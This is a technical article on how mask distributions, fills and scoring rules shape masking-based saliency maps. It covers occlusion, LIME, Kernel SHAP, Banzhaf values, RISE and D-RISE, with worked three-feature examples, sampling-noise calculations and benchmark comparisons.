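# Masking and counterfactual replacement in saliency explanations: how the choice of mask and fill shapes attribution maps

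## What it means to explain a prediction by masking its input

A saliency explanation shows which parts of an input mattered to one prediction of a machine-learning model. For an image classifier, it is usually an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which is a heat map that scores every pixel or region of the image. For a text classifier, it is a score for every word. Some methods get these scores by computing gradients back through the network. A large family of methods uses a cruder approach that works on any model with a readable output. These methods hide part of the input, put something in its place, run the model again and record how much the output changes.

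Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 published methods that explain a model by removing parts of its input. They trace the logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by removing one circumstance and checking whether the effect disappears. Removal is harder with a model because a network built for images of 224 by 224 pixels won't run on an image with missing pixels. The missing pixels have to be replaced with something, and the model will respond to the replacement as well as to the loss of the original pixels.

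### The recipe

Start by cutting the input x into d features, meaning units that one can hide: pixels, image patches, words, tokens or sentences. A mask m is a list of d numbers, one per feature, in which 1 keeps the feature and 0 hides it. The fill is whatever goes where a hidden feature was, such as black, grey, a blurred copy or generated content. The masked input is

m·x + (1 − m)·fill

with the multiplication running feature by feature. Feed this to the model and read off one number, usually the probability of the class in question. Call that number v(m). Repeat for many masks, then turn the collection of outputs into one score per feature.

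Explaining a prediction by masking requires three choices: the mask distribution, the fill and the scoring method. The mask distribution determines how many features are masked at once and which are masked together. Covert and colleagues divide the choices slightly differently, into how a method removes features, which model output it examines and how it summarises the results. Most methods that explain single predictions examine the prediction itself, so they differ mainly in their masks, fill and scoring.

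These choices can largely be combined freely, and they affect the scores. Covert and colleagues combined them in 30 ways to explain each of 256 predictions from a single model, which uses twelve census features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Setting a hidden feature to a fixed default, or to a value drawn uniformly from its range, gave scores quite different from those of fills that followed the data more closely.

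The fill determines what counts as removing part of an input. In the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, the strokes are white on black, and the gap at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9. A good attribution map of a 4 should mark that gap. But if the fill is black, masking the gap doesn't change the image, so the gap scores zero however much the model relies on it. Blurring fails to remove large smooth objects such as mountains, which remain recognizable after blurring.

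A more principled option is to average the model's output over the values that the hidden features are likely to take, given the visible ones. Covert and colleagues prove that only this approach keeps the model's outputs on partial inputs consistent with both the data and the laws of probability. But it is hard to compute, and they concede that it can make a feature look important even if the model never uses it, because the feature carries information about another one that the model does use.

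*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a standing dispute over how to fill masked features. One side prefers fills that ignore correlations between features, since these show what the model itself computes, while the other objects that such fills test the model on inputs that never occur. Much of the disagreement goes away once one specifies whether the explanation is meant to describe the model's mechanism or the information in the data. Even then, a masked input is often out-of-distribution (unlike anything in the training data), and the fill itself can push outputs in a consistent direction, which is called missingness bias.

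### Sliding a grey square

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether their image classifier was locating the object or using the background. They slid a grey square across each picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In a photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photo of a car, the internal detector with the strongest response was responding to the lettering, but the prediction was most sensitive to covering the wheel.

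The score for a patch is v(everything visible) − v(everything except that patch). All the weight therefore falls on the mask that hides nothing and the masks that hide a single patch.

Covert and colleagues list this fill as zeros, while Zeiler and Fergus describe a grey square. Both descriptions are probably right. The network received images with the average training image subtracted, and the average image in ImageNet, the photo collection used for training, is a roughly uniform grey. A zero in the network's input would therefore correspond to grey in the original image.

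Patch size is also a free choice. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper about a gradient-based map, includes occlusion maps made with patches from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels. It recommends 35 × 35 as a trade-off between sharp results and a smooth appearance. This recommendation is based on how the maps look. In the same maps, covering some regions raised the score for "tiger cat", possibly because those regions held evidence for a competing class.

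### Fitting a line to random masks

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides many features at once and uses a regression to estimate how much each one contributes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) takes words as the features of a text and superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels, as the features of an image. For each sample, LIME picks how many features to keep, with every number equally likely, and chooses that many at random. It then drops the other words or greys out the other superpixels. After perhaps 5,000 samples, it fits weights w so that w·m approximates v(m), and uses these weights as the scores. It caps the number of non-zero weights so that a person can read the result.

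LIME gives more weight to samples close to the original by multiplying each squared error by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the masked input and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. If every word in a text occurs once, a sample that keeps half the words lies at D = 0.29 under the cosine distance that LIME uses for text, and one that keeps a quarter lies at D = 0.5. With σ = 0.25, for example, their weights are about 0.25 and 0.02. LIME therefore favours masks that keep most of the input, and σ determines how strongly. Without the cap on how many features get non-zero weights, a very small σ gives nearly the same result as hiding one feature at a time.

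Masking the input can reveal problems that a classifier's accuracy does not. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

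Hiding superpixels can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photos "retro", because the tone covers the whole image. And where the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, which here are the features. All features start hidden and are revealed one by one in a random order. The Shapley value of feature i is the change in the output when i is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. Feature i is equally likely to appear at any position in the order, so every mask size gets the same total weight. The scores add up to v(everything visible) − v(everything hidden), a property called efficiency.

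An exact calculation needs the model's output on all 2^d masks, which is hopeless for more than about twenty features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found a way round this in Kernel SHAP, which recovers Shapley values from a linear fit like LIME's with different weights. A mask that keeps s of the d features gets the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

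where C(d, s) is the number of masks of that size. With ten features, one mask that keeps a single feature weighs 70 times as much as one that keeps five. The formula is infinite for the full and empty masks, so the fit has to match the model exactly on those two. In practice software draws a sample of masks: *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, samples them in proportion to these weights and always includes the full and empty ones.

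The average gives every mask size equal weight, but the equivalent regression puts most of its weight on the smallest and largest masks. The weights differ because the two procedures use masks differently. In the average, a pair of masks that differ only in feature i affects only the score of i, while in the regression each mask helps determine all the scores together. Lundberg and Lee derived the regression weights that make least squares reproduce the average.

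Covert and colleagues show how much hangs on this weighting. Drop the cap on non-zero weights, keep the linear fit, and change only the weights:

- If only the full mask and the masks with one feature hidden count, the fit returns the sliding-window scores.
- If all masks count equally, it returns the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value. Most masks hide about half the features, so middling sizes dominate: with ten features, 66% of all masks keep four, five or six.
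- The weights in the formula above return Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, tested whether the choice between sensible weightings matters. In a brief demonstration, replacing LIME's exponential weights with Shapley weights significantly changed how LIME divided non-linear effects among features.

### Three features by hand

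For example, a model might take an input with three features, A, B and C, and output 1 if A or B is visible and 0 otherwise. It could be a dog classifier that needs to see either the face (A) or the tail (B), where C is a patch of lawn. We assume that the fill has no effect of its own, so the model treats a hidden feature as absent.

Hiding A alone leaves B visible, so the output stays at 1 and A scores 1 − 1 = 0. Hiding B or C alone also gives 0. The sliding window therefore returns a blank map, in which the face has the same score as the lawn.

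Masking can also hide several features at random. Each feature stays visible with keep probability p = 0.5, independently of the others, and its score is the mean output when it is visible minus the mean output when it is hidden. (This score is the Banzhaf value; RISE, a method built on random masks, uses only the mean when visible.) With A visible, the output is always 1. With A hidden, the output is 1 only if B is visible, which happens half the time. So A scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and B scores the same by symmetry. The mean output is 0.75 whether C is visible or hidden, so C scores 0.

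The Shapley value also gives A and B equal credit. Whichever is added first turns on the model's output and receives all the credit, and each comes first in half of the orders.

For a general keep probability, A's score works out as 1 − p, the chance that B is hidden. At p = 0.9 it is only 0.1. The size of the score depends on the masks as much as on the model. It helps to compare a second model, one that outputs 1 only if A and B are both visible:

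| Scores for A, B, C | A or B is enough | A and B are both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one feature at a time | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Random masks, p = 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 0.9, 0 |
| Random masks, p = 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

Random masks and Shapley values give A and B credit in the left-hand column, but at p = 0.5 the two models get identical maps, even though the first works with either part alone and the second fails if either is removed. The weights of a linear fit don't show this difference because the fit has no term for the interaction between A and B. For the first model, the best fit to all eight masks has weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 plus a constant of 0.25, and it misses the true output by exactly 0.25 on every mask.

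Real inputs often contain redundant evidence, since neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Covert and colleagues explained a digit classifier using a second model, trained to reproduce the classifier's outputs when pixels were missing. Removing one pixel at a time had a negligible effect and produced a noisy map. Shapley values, with missing pixels handled the same way, gave the clearest map in the comparison.

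### Scoring the scores

Two methods often give different maps of the same prediction, and there is rarely a known correct map to check them against. People want a map to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used rather than what looks right to a person. The common tests of faithfulness mask the input again, in the order given by the map's scores.

The deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's confidence as features are hidden one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. A lower score is better because confidence should drop sharply early on if the map ranks the right features highest. The insertion score is the area under the confidence curve as features are revealed in the same order, starting from a fully hidden or blurred input, and a higher score is better.

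In the example where A or B is enough, deleting in the order A, B, C gives confidences of 1, 1, 0, 0, and the area under the curve is 0.5 if the points are joined with straight lines. Putting C first raises the area to 0.83. Under insertion, the same two rankings score 0.83 and 0.5. A lower area is better for deletion and a higher one for insertion, so the correct map scores better on both tests. Each test also requires a choice of fill, and Covert and colleagues found that maps score better when they were made with the same fill as the test.

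Work on text mostly uses two related measures, which Sarpong and Commey credit to DeYoung and colleagues. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output after removing the top k features, so a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only the top k, so a low score is good, despite the name. With k = 1 and the ranking A, B, C, sufficiency is a perfect 0 because A alone keeps the output at 1. Comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible result for this model, because B is still there when A is removed. The sliding window has the same problem. At k = 2, A and B are both removed and comprehensiveness rises to 1.

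## How RISE scores pixels by averaging thousands of random masks

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) hides about half of an image at random, thousands of times. Each pixel's score is the model's average output on the masked images in which that pixel was visible. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) designed it to need only the model's outputs and, unlike LIME, not to start by cutting the image into superpixels.

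### The score and its estimate

Let I be the image, M a random mask and f the model's output for the class in question. RISE fills hidden pixels with zeros, so the masked input is just the image multiplied by the mask, pixel by pixel, written I⊙M. The score of a pixel λ is

S(λ) = E[f(I⊙M) | M(λ) = 1]

which is the expected output over the masks that keep λ. If λ belongs to something the model relies on, that average should be higher than it is for other pixels.

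To compute the score, write the expectation as a sum over masks m, each weighted by its probability given that λ is visible. If m keeps λ, that probability is P(M = m)/p, where p is the keep probability. If m hides λ, it is 0. The expression m(λ)·P(M = m)/p covers both cases, so

S(λ) = (1/p) · Σ f(I⊙m) · m(λ) · P(M = m)

There are far too many masks to run them all. RISE draws N of them and uses the estimate

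S(λ) ≈ (1/(pN)) · Σ f(I⊙Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

The map is therefore a sum of the masks, each weighted by the model's output on the corresponding masked image. For example, suppose p = 0.5 and four masks give outputs of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A pixel visible only under the first two masks scores (0.9 + 0.7)/(0.5 × 4) = 0.8, and a pixel visible only under the last two masks scores 0.15.

A classifier returns probabilities for all its classes at once, so one set of runs is enough to draw a map for every class.

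### Drawing the masks

Petsiuk and colleagues worked with images of 224 by 224 pixels and made each mask in three steps:

1. Draw a 7×7 grid and set each cell to 1 with probability p = 0.5, and otherwise to 0, independently of the other cells.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256×256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring cells. Each cell is now 32 pixels wide, and the mask is one cell larger than the image in each direction.
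3. Cut out a 224×224 window at a random offset of 0 to 32 pixels in each direction.

They used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, two standard image classifiers, and chose both numbers empirically.

Interpolation leaves values between 0 and 1 in the mask, so RISE dims many pixels without blacking them out. Each pixel's score is therefore an average of the model's outputs, weighted by how much of that pixel's brightness each mask preserved.

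With 49 cells and p = 0.5, about 95% of masks keep between 18 and 31 cells, so RISE almost never tests the model on a nearly complete image. The sliding window of Zeiler and Fergus uses only nearly complete images.

Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for not drawing each pixel independently. Slight changes to individual pixels can have an adversarial effect, changing the model's output far more than their visible effect on the image would suggest. An image of this size also has 2^50,176 possible pixel masks, compared with 2^49 for the grid, and they say the larger space takes more samples to cover. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), who reuse these masks in *RELAX* to explain a network's internal representation of an image, add that independent pixels rarely form smooth masks that cover different portions of the image. For example, in a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, independent masking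 at p = 0.5 would leave about 512 of the 1,024 pixels visible, give or take 16. The image would look like static, and a mask would almost never hide a whole feature such as a dog's face.

The size of the mask cells limits the map's resolution. If the output depended only on the brightness of a single pixel and rose in proportion to it, the RISE map would show a smooth bump about 46 pixels wide at half its height, fading out 64 pixels from the centre in each direction. The random shift keeps the grid lines from showing in the map, but it can't recover detail finer than the cells. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) reports that smaller cells tend to give more precise maps when an image contains several objects. The next section discusses the choice of cell size, along with the keep probability and the fill.

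### What the average measures

A RISE score contains a constant that has nothing to do with the pixel. Take independent masks of zeros and ones, before any smoothing. Every feature is visible with probability p, so the mean output over all masks is

E[f] = p·E[f | kept] + (1 − p)·E[f | hidden]

and rearranging gives

E[f | kept] = E[f] + (1 − p)·(E[f | kept] − E[f | hidden])

The left-hand side is the RISE score. E[f] is the same for every feature, so the ranking depends only on the difference in the last bracket. Because features are masked independently, the others are just as likely to be visible whether a given feature is kept or hidden, so the difference is that feature's own average effect.

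At p = 0.5 that difference is the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting, where it measures how often one voter's choice decides the result. For a feature, it is the change in output when the feature is revealed, averaged with equal weight over all 2^(d−1) combinations of the other d − 1 features. RISE at p = 0.5 therefore returns E[f] plus half the Banzhaf value, and it ranks features in the same order. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) sets out the same relation as weights on masks. Both methods give a weight of 1/2^(d−1) to every mask that keeps the feature. For masks that hide it, the Banzhaf value uses a weight of −1/2^(d−1) and RISE uses zero.

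For the dog classifier from the previous section that needs either the face (A) or the tail (B), the RISE scores for face, tail and lawn are 1, 1 and 0.75. For the classifier that needs both parts, they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. Neither model uses the lawn, yet it scores 0.75 in one map and 0.25 in the other. Heat-map software often stretches each map's colours from its lowest score to its highest, which would make these two maps look identical.

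Unlike Shapley values, Banzhaf values need not add up to the total change in output. If revealing any one of three cells is enough to raise the model's output from 0 to 1, each cell has a Banzhaf value of 0.25, and the three values sum to 0.75 rather than 1.

The offset is large in practice. In *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020) ran RISE on traffic signs and got one map with scores from 0.016 to 0.023 and another with scores from 0.375 to 0.550. No single threshold could separate relevant pixels from irrelevant ones in both. They instead score each pixel by E[f | kept] − E[f | hidden]. To estimate this, they replace Mᵢ(λ)/p with (Mᵢ(λ) − p)/(p(1 − p)). Irrelevant background then scores near zero, and evidence against a class scores negative, as a necktie did in the map for "suit".

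This correction subtracts the average output from the RISE map and divides the result by 1 − p. It makes the map easier to read, but if the masks are the same, it can't change the order of the pixels. Deletion and insertion scores depend only on that order, so they stay the same.

For the smoothed masks that RISE uses, a pixel's score is E[f] + Cov(f, M(λ))/p, where Cov is the covariance between the output and the mask's value at that pixel. The offset E[f] is the same as before, but neighbouring pixels brighten and darken together, so each pixel's score also includes some of what its neighbours contribute.

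### Sampling noise

The four masks in the earlier example had outputs of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A pixel visible under only the first three scores (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2)/(0.5 × 4) = 0.9, although the average output with that pixel visible is 0.6. The two differ because RISE divides by the expected number of masks that keep the pixel, pN = 2, instead of the actual number, 3. Using thousands of masks reduces this mismatch but doesn't eliminate it.

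The size of this error is easiest to work out for a model that ignores the image and always outputs c. The true map is flat. The estimate at each pixel is c·K/(pN), where K is the number of masks that keep the pixel. K follows a binomial distribution with standard deviation √(Np(1 − p)), so the noise in the score has standard deviation

c·√((1 − p)/(pN))

For c = 1, p = 0.5 and N = 8,000, this is 0.011. Smoothing lowers it by about a third, to roughly 0.0075, because smoothed mask values vary less than zeros and ones. Smoothing also makes the noise harder to spot, because neighbouring pixels have similar errors, which form blotches about as wide as the bump a real but tiny cue would produce.

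Noise of 0.011 matters more when the relevant pixels score only slightly above the background. Suppose the model can recognise an object from any one of eight cells, about a sixth of the image. Each of these cells makes a difference only when the other seven are hidden, so its Banzhaf value is 1/128 and its RISE score is only 0.004 above the background. The output is close to 1 on nearly every mask, so the noise stays near 0.011, almost three times this difference. In principle, RISE handles redundant evidence better than the sliding window because the expected score of each cell is above the background, but with 8,000 masks the noise may still hide the difference.

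Real outputs vary from mask to mask, which adds more noise. Maps like the traffic-sign one, with scores around 0.02, are most vulnerable to it. If an average that low came from outputs near 1 on a few masks and near 0 on the rest, the noise would be about 0.002 with Hatakeyama and colleagues' 8,000 masks, nearly a third of the map's range.

The formula has no term for the number of cells, so the size of the mask space, Petsiuk and colleagues' second reason for using a grid, matters only indirectly. Finer cells don't increase this noise, but hiding one of them usually changes the output less, which makes the signal weaker relative to the noise.

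Halving the noise in a RISE map takes four times as many masks. *GeoXplain* (2026), which applied RISE to weather models, compared maps made from independent draws of masks. The average correlation between maps rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024, though on only a handful of cases. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) shows an ImageNet photo for which three runs of 32,768 masks still gave different maps.

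Wickstrøm and colleagues derive a guarantee for their own score, which averages numbers between 0 and 1. The error at a pixel stays below t with probability 1 − δ if the number of masks is at least ln(2/δ)/(2t²). They use 3,000 masks and state that this keeps the error below 0.01 with probability 0.99. This seems to be a mistake, because their formula requires about 26,500 masks for that. With 3,000 masks, the error is guaranteed to stay below 0.03 with the same probability.

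Part of the noise is avoidable. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) estimates the value of individual training examples, which is a different problem, but its estimator would also work here. It averages the samples that include an item separately from those that leave it out, dividing each sum by the actual count. If the output is always c, both averages are exactly c and the noise is zero, but some noise remains when the output varies.

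Repeating a run shows how noisy a RISE map is only if the random seed changes. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise*, a separate implementation with the same defaults of 8,000 masks, a 7×7 grid and p = 0.5, sets the seed to 0 unless the user changes it. A second run then draws the same masks and returns the same map, including its noise, so agreement between the two runs is not evidence that the map has converged.

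### Benchmark results

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion scores in the same paper as RISE and used them to compare it with three other methods on ImageNet's validation images. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |
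| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |

RISE scores best in every column, ahead even of Grad-CAM, which has access to the network's gradients. Its narrowest lead is 0.0034, over LIME on VGG16 deletion, where RISE's standard deviation over three runs is 0.0025. On ResNet50 its standard deviations are 0.0006 or less. But these figures describe averages over many images, which largely cancel out the noise in individual maps.

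The methods also differed in how many times they ran the model. RISE ran ResNet50 8,000 times per image, while LIME used 1,000 samples. The sliding window, a 64-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time, has 441 positions. The table doesn't separate the effect of RISE's masks from the effect of its extra runs. The fill may also have helped, since RISE and the deletion test both set pixels to zero, and a map tends to score better when it shares the test's fill. But the fill can't explain all of RISE's lead, because RISE also scores best on insertion, which starts from a blurred image.

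In the pointing game, a different kind of test, a map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside a box that people drew around an object of the class. The table gives the percentage of hits on two photo collections, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, for RISE and the two strongest competing methods. One, CAM (class activation mapping), uses the network's last feature maps and works only on certain architectures. The other, c-MWP, passes importance back through the layers from the output.

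| Model and photos | RISE | c-MWP | CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, VOC | 87.33 | 80.00 | – |
| VGG16, COCO | 50.71 | 49.60 | – |
| ResNet50, VOC | 88.94 | 89.20 | 90.60 |
| ResNet50, COCO | 55.58 | 57.4 | 58.4 |

In the pointing game, RISE scores highest on VGG16 but lower than both white-box methods on ResNet50. Petsiuk and colleagues reasonably give this test less weight than the other two. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful map should mark the road, but that may count as a miss.

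RISE no longer has the best deletion and insertion scores. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, describe RISE and its relatives as only moderately faithful and credit the best scores to search methods. The basic search method tries every remaining region at each step and adds the one that raises the model's score most. With 64 regions, that takes about 2,000 model runs, fewer than RISE needs. But part of the search's lead comes from optimising nearly the same quantity that insertion measures. RISE is still useful as a common baseline because it needs no access to a network's internals. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it, with 4,000 masks on an 8×8 grid, as a control when comparing explanations across architectures.

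### Sheep, cows and captions

ResNet50 predicted both "sheep" and "cow" for a photo of several sheep. RISE highlighted the white animals for "sheep" and a black one for "cow". In a photo of two birds, the same model gave "bird" 100% and "person" 39%, and most of the evidence for "person" was on the left-hand bird.

These maps help anyone trying to fix an error by showing which part of the image caused it, though they don't explain why that part misled the model. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep, but they didn't check, and the map doesn't show whether the model responded to the animal's colour, shape or posture.

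RISE works with any model that returns a number, so the RISE paper also applies it to image captioning. Here f is the probability of the next word, given the masked image and the words so far. For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", the paper shows separate maps for "horse", "carriage" and "white", which isn't in the caption. This was a demonstration on one photo, with no measure of accuracy.

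The RISE paper also acknowledges that some maps are noisy, especially when objects in the image vary in size. In the failure examples, RISE finds the important features but leaves blotches over the background, which the paper attributes partly to sampling a limited number of masks.

### Object detectors and D-RISE

An object detector is harder to explain because it has no single output for "the person on the left". It proposes many boxes, each with coordinates, a list of class probabilities and often an objectness score, the estimated probability that the box contains any object. Masking the image changes these proposals, so the original box may have no exact match among the new ones.

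Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solved this with D-RISE, which keeps RISE's masks and replaces the class probability with a measure of similarity. For a target detection t and a proposal j from the masked image, the similarity is

s(t, j) = IoU(box t, box j) × cos(classes t, classes j) × objectness of j

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The cosine compares the two lists of class probabilities. A proposal with an IoU of 0.8, a cosine of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5 has a similarity of 0.36. Because the terms are multiplied, a proposal needs a high value for each one, and a perfectly placed box with the wrong label has a low similarity. For detectors without an objectness score, such as Faster R-CNN, D-RISE leaves out that term.

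Each mask's weight is the highest similarity among all proposals on that masked image, and the map is again the weighted sum of the masks. They mostly used 5,000 masks with p = 0.5 and a 16×16 grid. That took about 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN on one V100 graphics processor, and the same runs were used for every detection in the image. Maps from a finer 30×30 grid had more speckles. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) later adapted the similarity to YOLOv8, relying on box position and objectness.

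The target can be an object the detector missed. YOLOv3 missed a backpack in one photo, but a map for the correct box still highlighted its straps. This suggests that the detector responded to the straps but lost the object at a later stage. Other maps showed detectors relying on context outside the box, such as ski poles for skis and the tap for a sink.

On YOLOv3, D-RISE hit the target's box in 97% of pointing-game trials, against 73% for a plain gradient map and 52% for Grad-CAM. Its insertion score was also better, at 0.562 against 0.456 and 0.405, but on deletion it barely beat the gradient map (0.0440 against 0.0464). The baselines were weak because they explained only a class probability, and Grad-CAM highlighted every object of similar classes. The deletion and insertion tests also used D-RISE's own similarity measure.

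Petsiuk and colleagues ran a more convincing test, in which the correct answer was known. They trained YOLOv3 on photos in which a coloured dot marked a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign, then moved the dot elsewhere. In one photo, the detector detected a hydrant where there was only background, and the D-RISE map for that false detection correctly highlighted the dot. However, a small dot with no substitute elsewhere in the image is the easiest kind of evidence for random masks to find.

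## Changing the grid, the keep probability and the fill in RISE

RISE has four settings: the number of masks, the grid size, the keep probability p and the fill. Petsiuk and colleagues used a 7×7 grid, p = 0.5 and a fill of zeros throughout. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, varied all four and concluded that methods of this kind are unreliable and that nobody should use the current ones in practice. Their experiments show that the settings matter, but some of the instability comes from how they measured it. Much of the rest probably comes from redundant evidence in the image, which a different keep probability can handle.

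### How many maps converge

Brunke and colleagues explained ResNet50's predictions with up to 32,768 masks per map, about four times the usual 8,000. They made each map three times from independent sets of masks and computed the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences over all pixels) between the results. They counted a map as converged if the three versions ended less than 2,000 apart. For a photo of a bull mastiff, some pairs were still over this limit after 8,000 masks, but the three maps were almost indistinguishable after 32,768. The maps converged for only 389 of 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photos.

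That number depends heavily on the limit of 2,000. Brunke and colleagues plotted a histogram of the distances for their 1,000 photos and set the limit at its peak, the most common distance. Distances can't fall below zero but can be very large, so a histogram like this usually has a long right-hand tail, with more than half of the photos above the peak. Setting the limit there made a high failure rate almost certain. They looked at maps that passed and found them good, but that doesn't show that the maps just over the limit were bad.

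The limit also seems strict. Two maps with raw scores between 0 and 1 can be at most 224 apart on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so the authors must have stretched the scores first, probably to the range 0 to 255 that image files use. On that scale, a distance of 2,000 means a typical difference of 9 levels per pixel, or 3.5% of the range. Stretching also magnifies the noise in maps whose scores lie close together. For the two maps by Hatakeyama and colleagues in the previous section, two runs would have to agree to within about 0.0002 on the map with the narrow range of scores, but only to within 0.006 on the other.

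### Stable averages and unstable maps

These failures seem inconsistent with the small run-to-run variation that Petsiuk and colleagues reported for their benchmark, at most 0.0006 on ResNet50. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, repeated the experiment with three runs on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and got a standard deviation of 0.0145 for deletion, at least 24 times as large. He looked for the cause but didn't find it.

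The two figures probably measure different things. The first is the spread of a dataset average, while Sakowicz's appears to be the spread for a typical single image. If so, a second run on one photo changes its deletion score by about as much as RISE's average lead of 0.014 over LIME. A benchmark can therefore rank methods reliably even though the map of any one photo remains uncertain.

Sakowicz also compared the maps themselves and found an average similarity of 0.9996 between runs, where 1 means identical. This is weak evidence against Brunke and colleagues, because the measure he used, the structural similarity index (SSIM), can be high even when faint patterns differ. Its formula includes small constants that pull the result towards 1 when both maps vary little. In a side test with 50,000 masks per map, SSIM was at least 0.994 for every setting, while a measure that compares the directions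 of edges gave between 0.88 and 0.98. Saying that maps have converged is therefore not very informative without stating how much disagreement is acceptable.

Some RISE maps fail badly on any measure. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, found that about 7.4% of RISE maps resembled the plain average of all the masks, with a correlation above 0.8. This happens when the model's output hardly changes whatever the mask hides, as when the object fills the frame. Every mask then gets nearly the same weight, and the map shows only which places the random masks left visible most often. Two such photos get nearly the same map if they are explained with the same masks, and using a different set of masks changes the map. Dividing by each pixel's actual visibility, the correction described in the previous section, would turn these false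 patterns into a flat map.

### The goldfish and the keep probability

One of the photos that failed to converge showed several goldfish. At p = 0.5, the three runs never came close to the limit. At p = 0.1 they converged, but only as the number of masks approached 32,768. Brunke and colleagues suggest that with half the image visible, at least one fish nearly always shows, so every masked image gets a high score.

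A small calculation supports them. Suppose k cells each contain one fish, and the model outputs 1 if any of these cells is visible and 0 otherwise. A fish cell scores 1, because the output is always 1 when that cell is visible. A cell of plain water scores the probability that at least one fish is visible, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The gap between the two scores is

(1 − p)^k

With five fish, lowering p from 0.5 to 0.1 increases the gap nineteenfold, from 0.03 to 0.59. The noise also grows, because fewer masks show any given cell, but only threefold. By the noise formula in the previous section, the standard deviation of a fish cell's score with 32,768 masks rises from 0.0055 to 0.017. With eight fish, as in the previous section's example of eight cells, the gap at p = 0.5 is below the noise even with this many masks, while at p = 0.1 it is still 0.43.

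The opposite case is a model that outputs 1 only if all k parts of an object are visible. A relevant cell then scores p^(k−1), the probability that the other parts are visible, and an irrelevant cell scores p^k. The gap is

p^(k−1) · (1 − p)

which is largest at p = (k − 1)/k. For five parts that is 0.8, and at p = 0.1 the gap almost vanishes, since only one mask in 100,000 shows all five parts.

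Real objects often combine the two cases. For example, an image might contain five fish, each covering two cells. A fish is recognisable only when both of its cells are visible, but one recognisable fish is enough for the prediction. The gap is then (1 − p) · p · (1 − p²)⁴. The table gives the gaps for all three cases.

| Keep probability | Any one of five cells | Any one of five two-cell fish | All five cells |
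|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.590 | 0.086 | 0.0001 |
| 0.3 | 0.168 | 0.144 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.079 | 0.031 |
| 0.7 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.072 |
| 0.9 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.066 |

A low keep probability therefore brings out parts of the image that are sufficient on their own, while a high one brings out parts that the model needs together. When Brunke and colleagues tried five keep probabilities on the goldfish photo with grids from 5×5 to 11×11, no map converged at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. This is roughly what we would expect from the two middle columns of the table if the photo held a few more than five fish.

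Photos with many objects can't explain most of the 611 failures, however. By Sakowicz's count, only 23% of ImageNet's validation images contain two or more labelled objects, and 5% contain five or more. A single large object can also supply redundant evidence. In images with one object, the box around it covers 49% of the picture on average, or about 24 cells of a 7×7 grid, and a network may need only a few of those cells.

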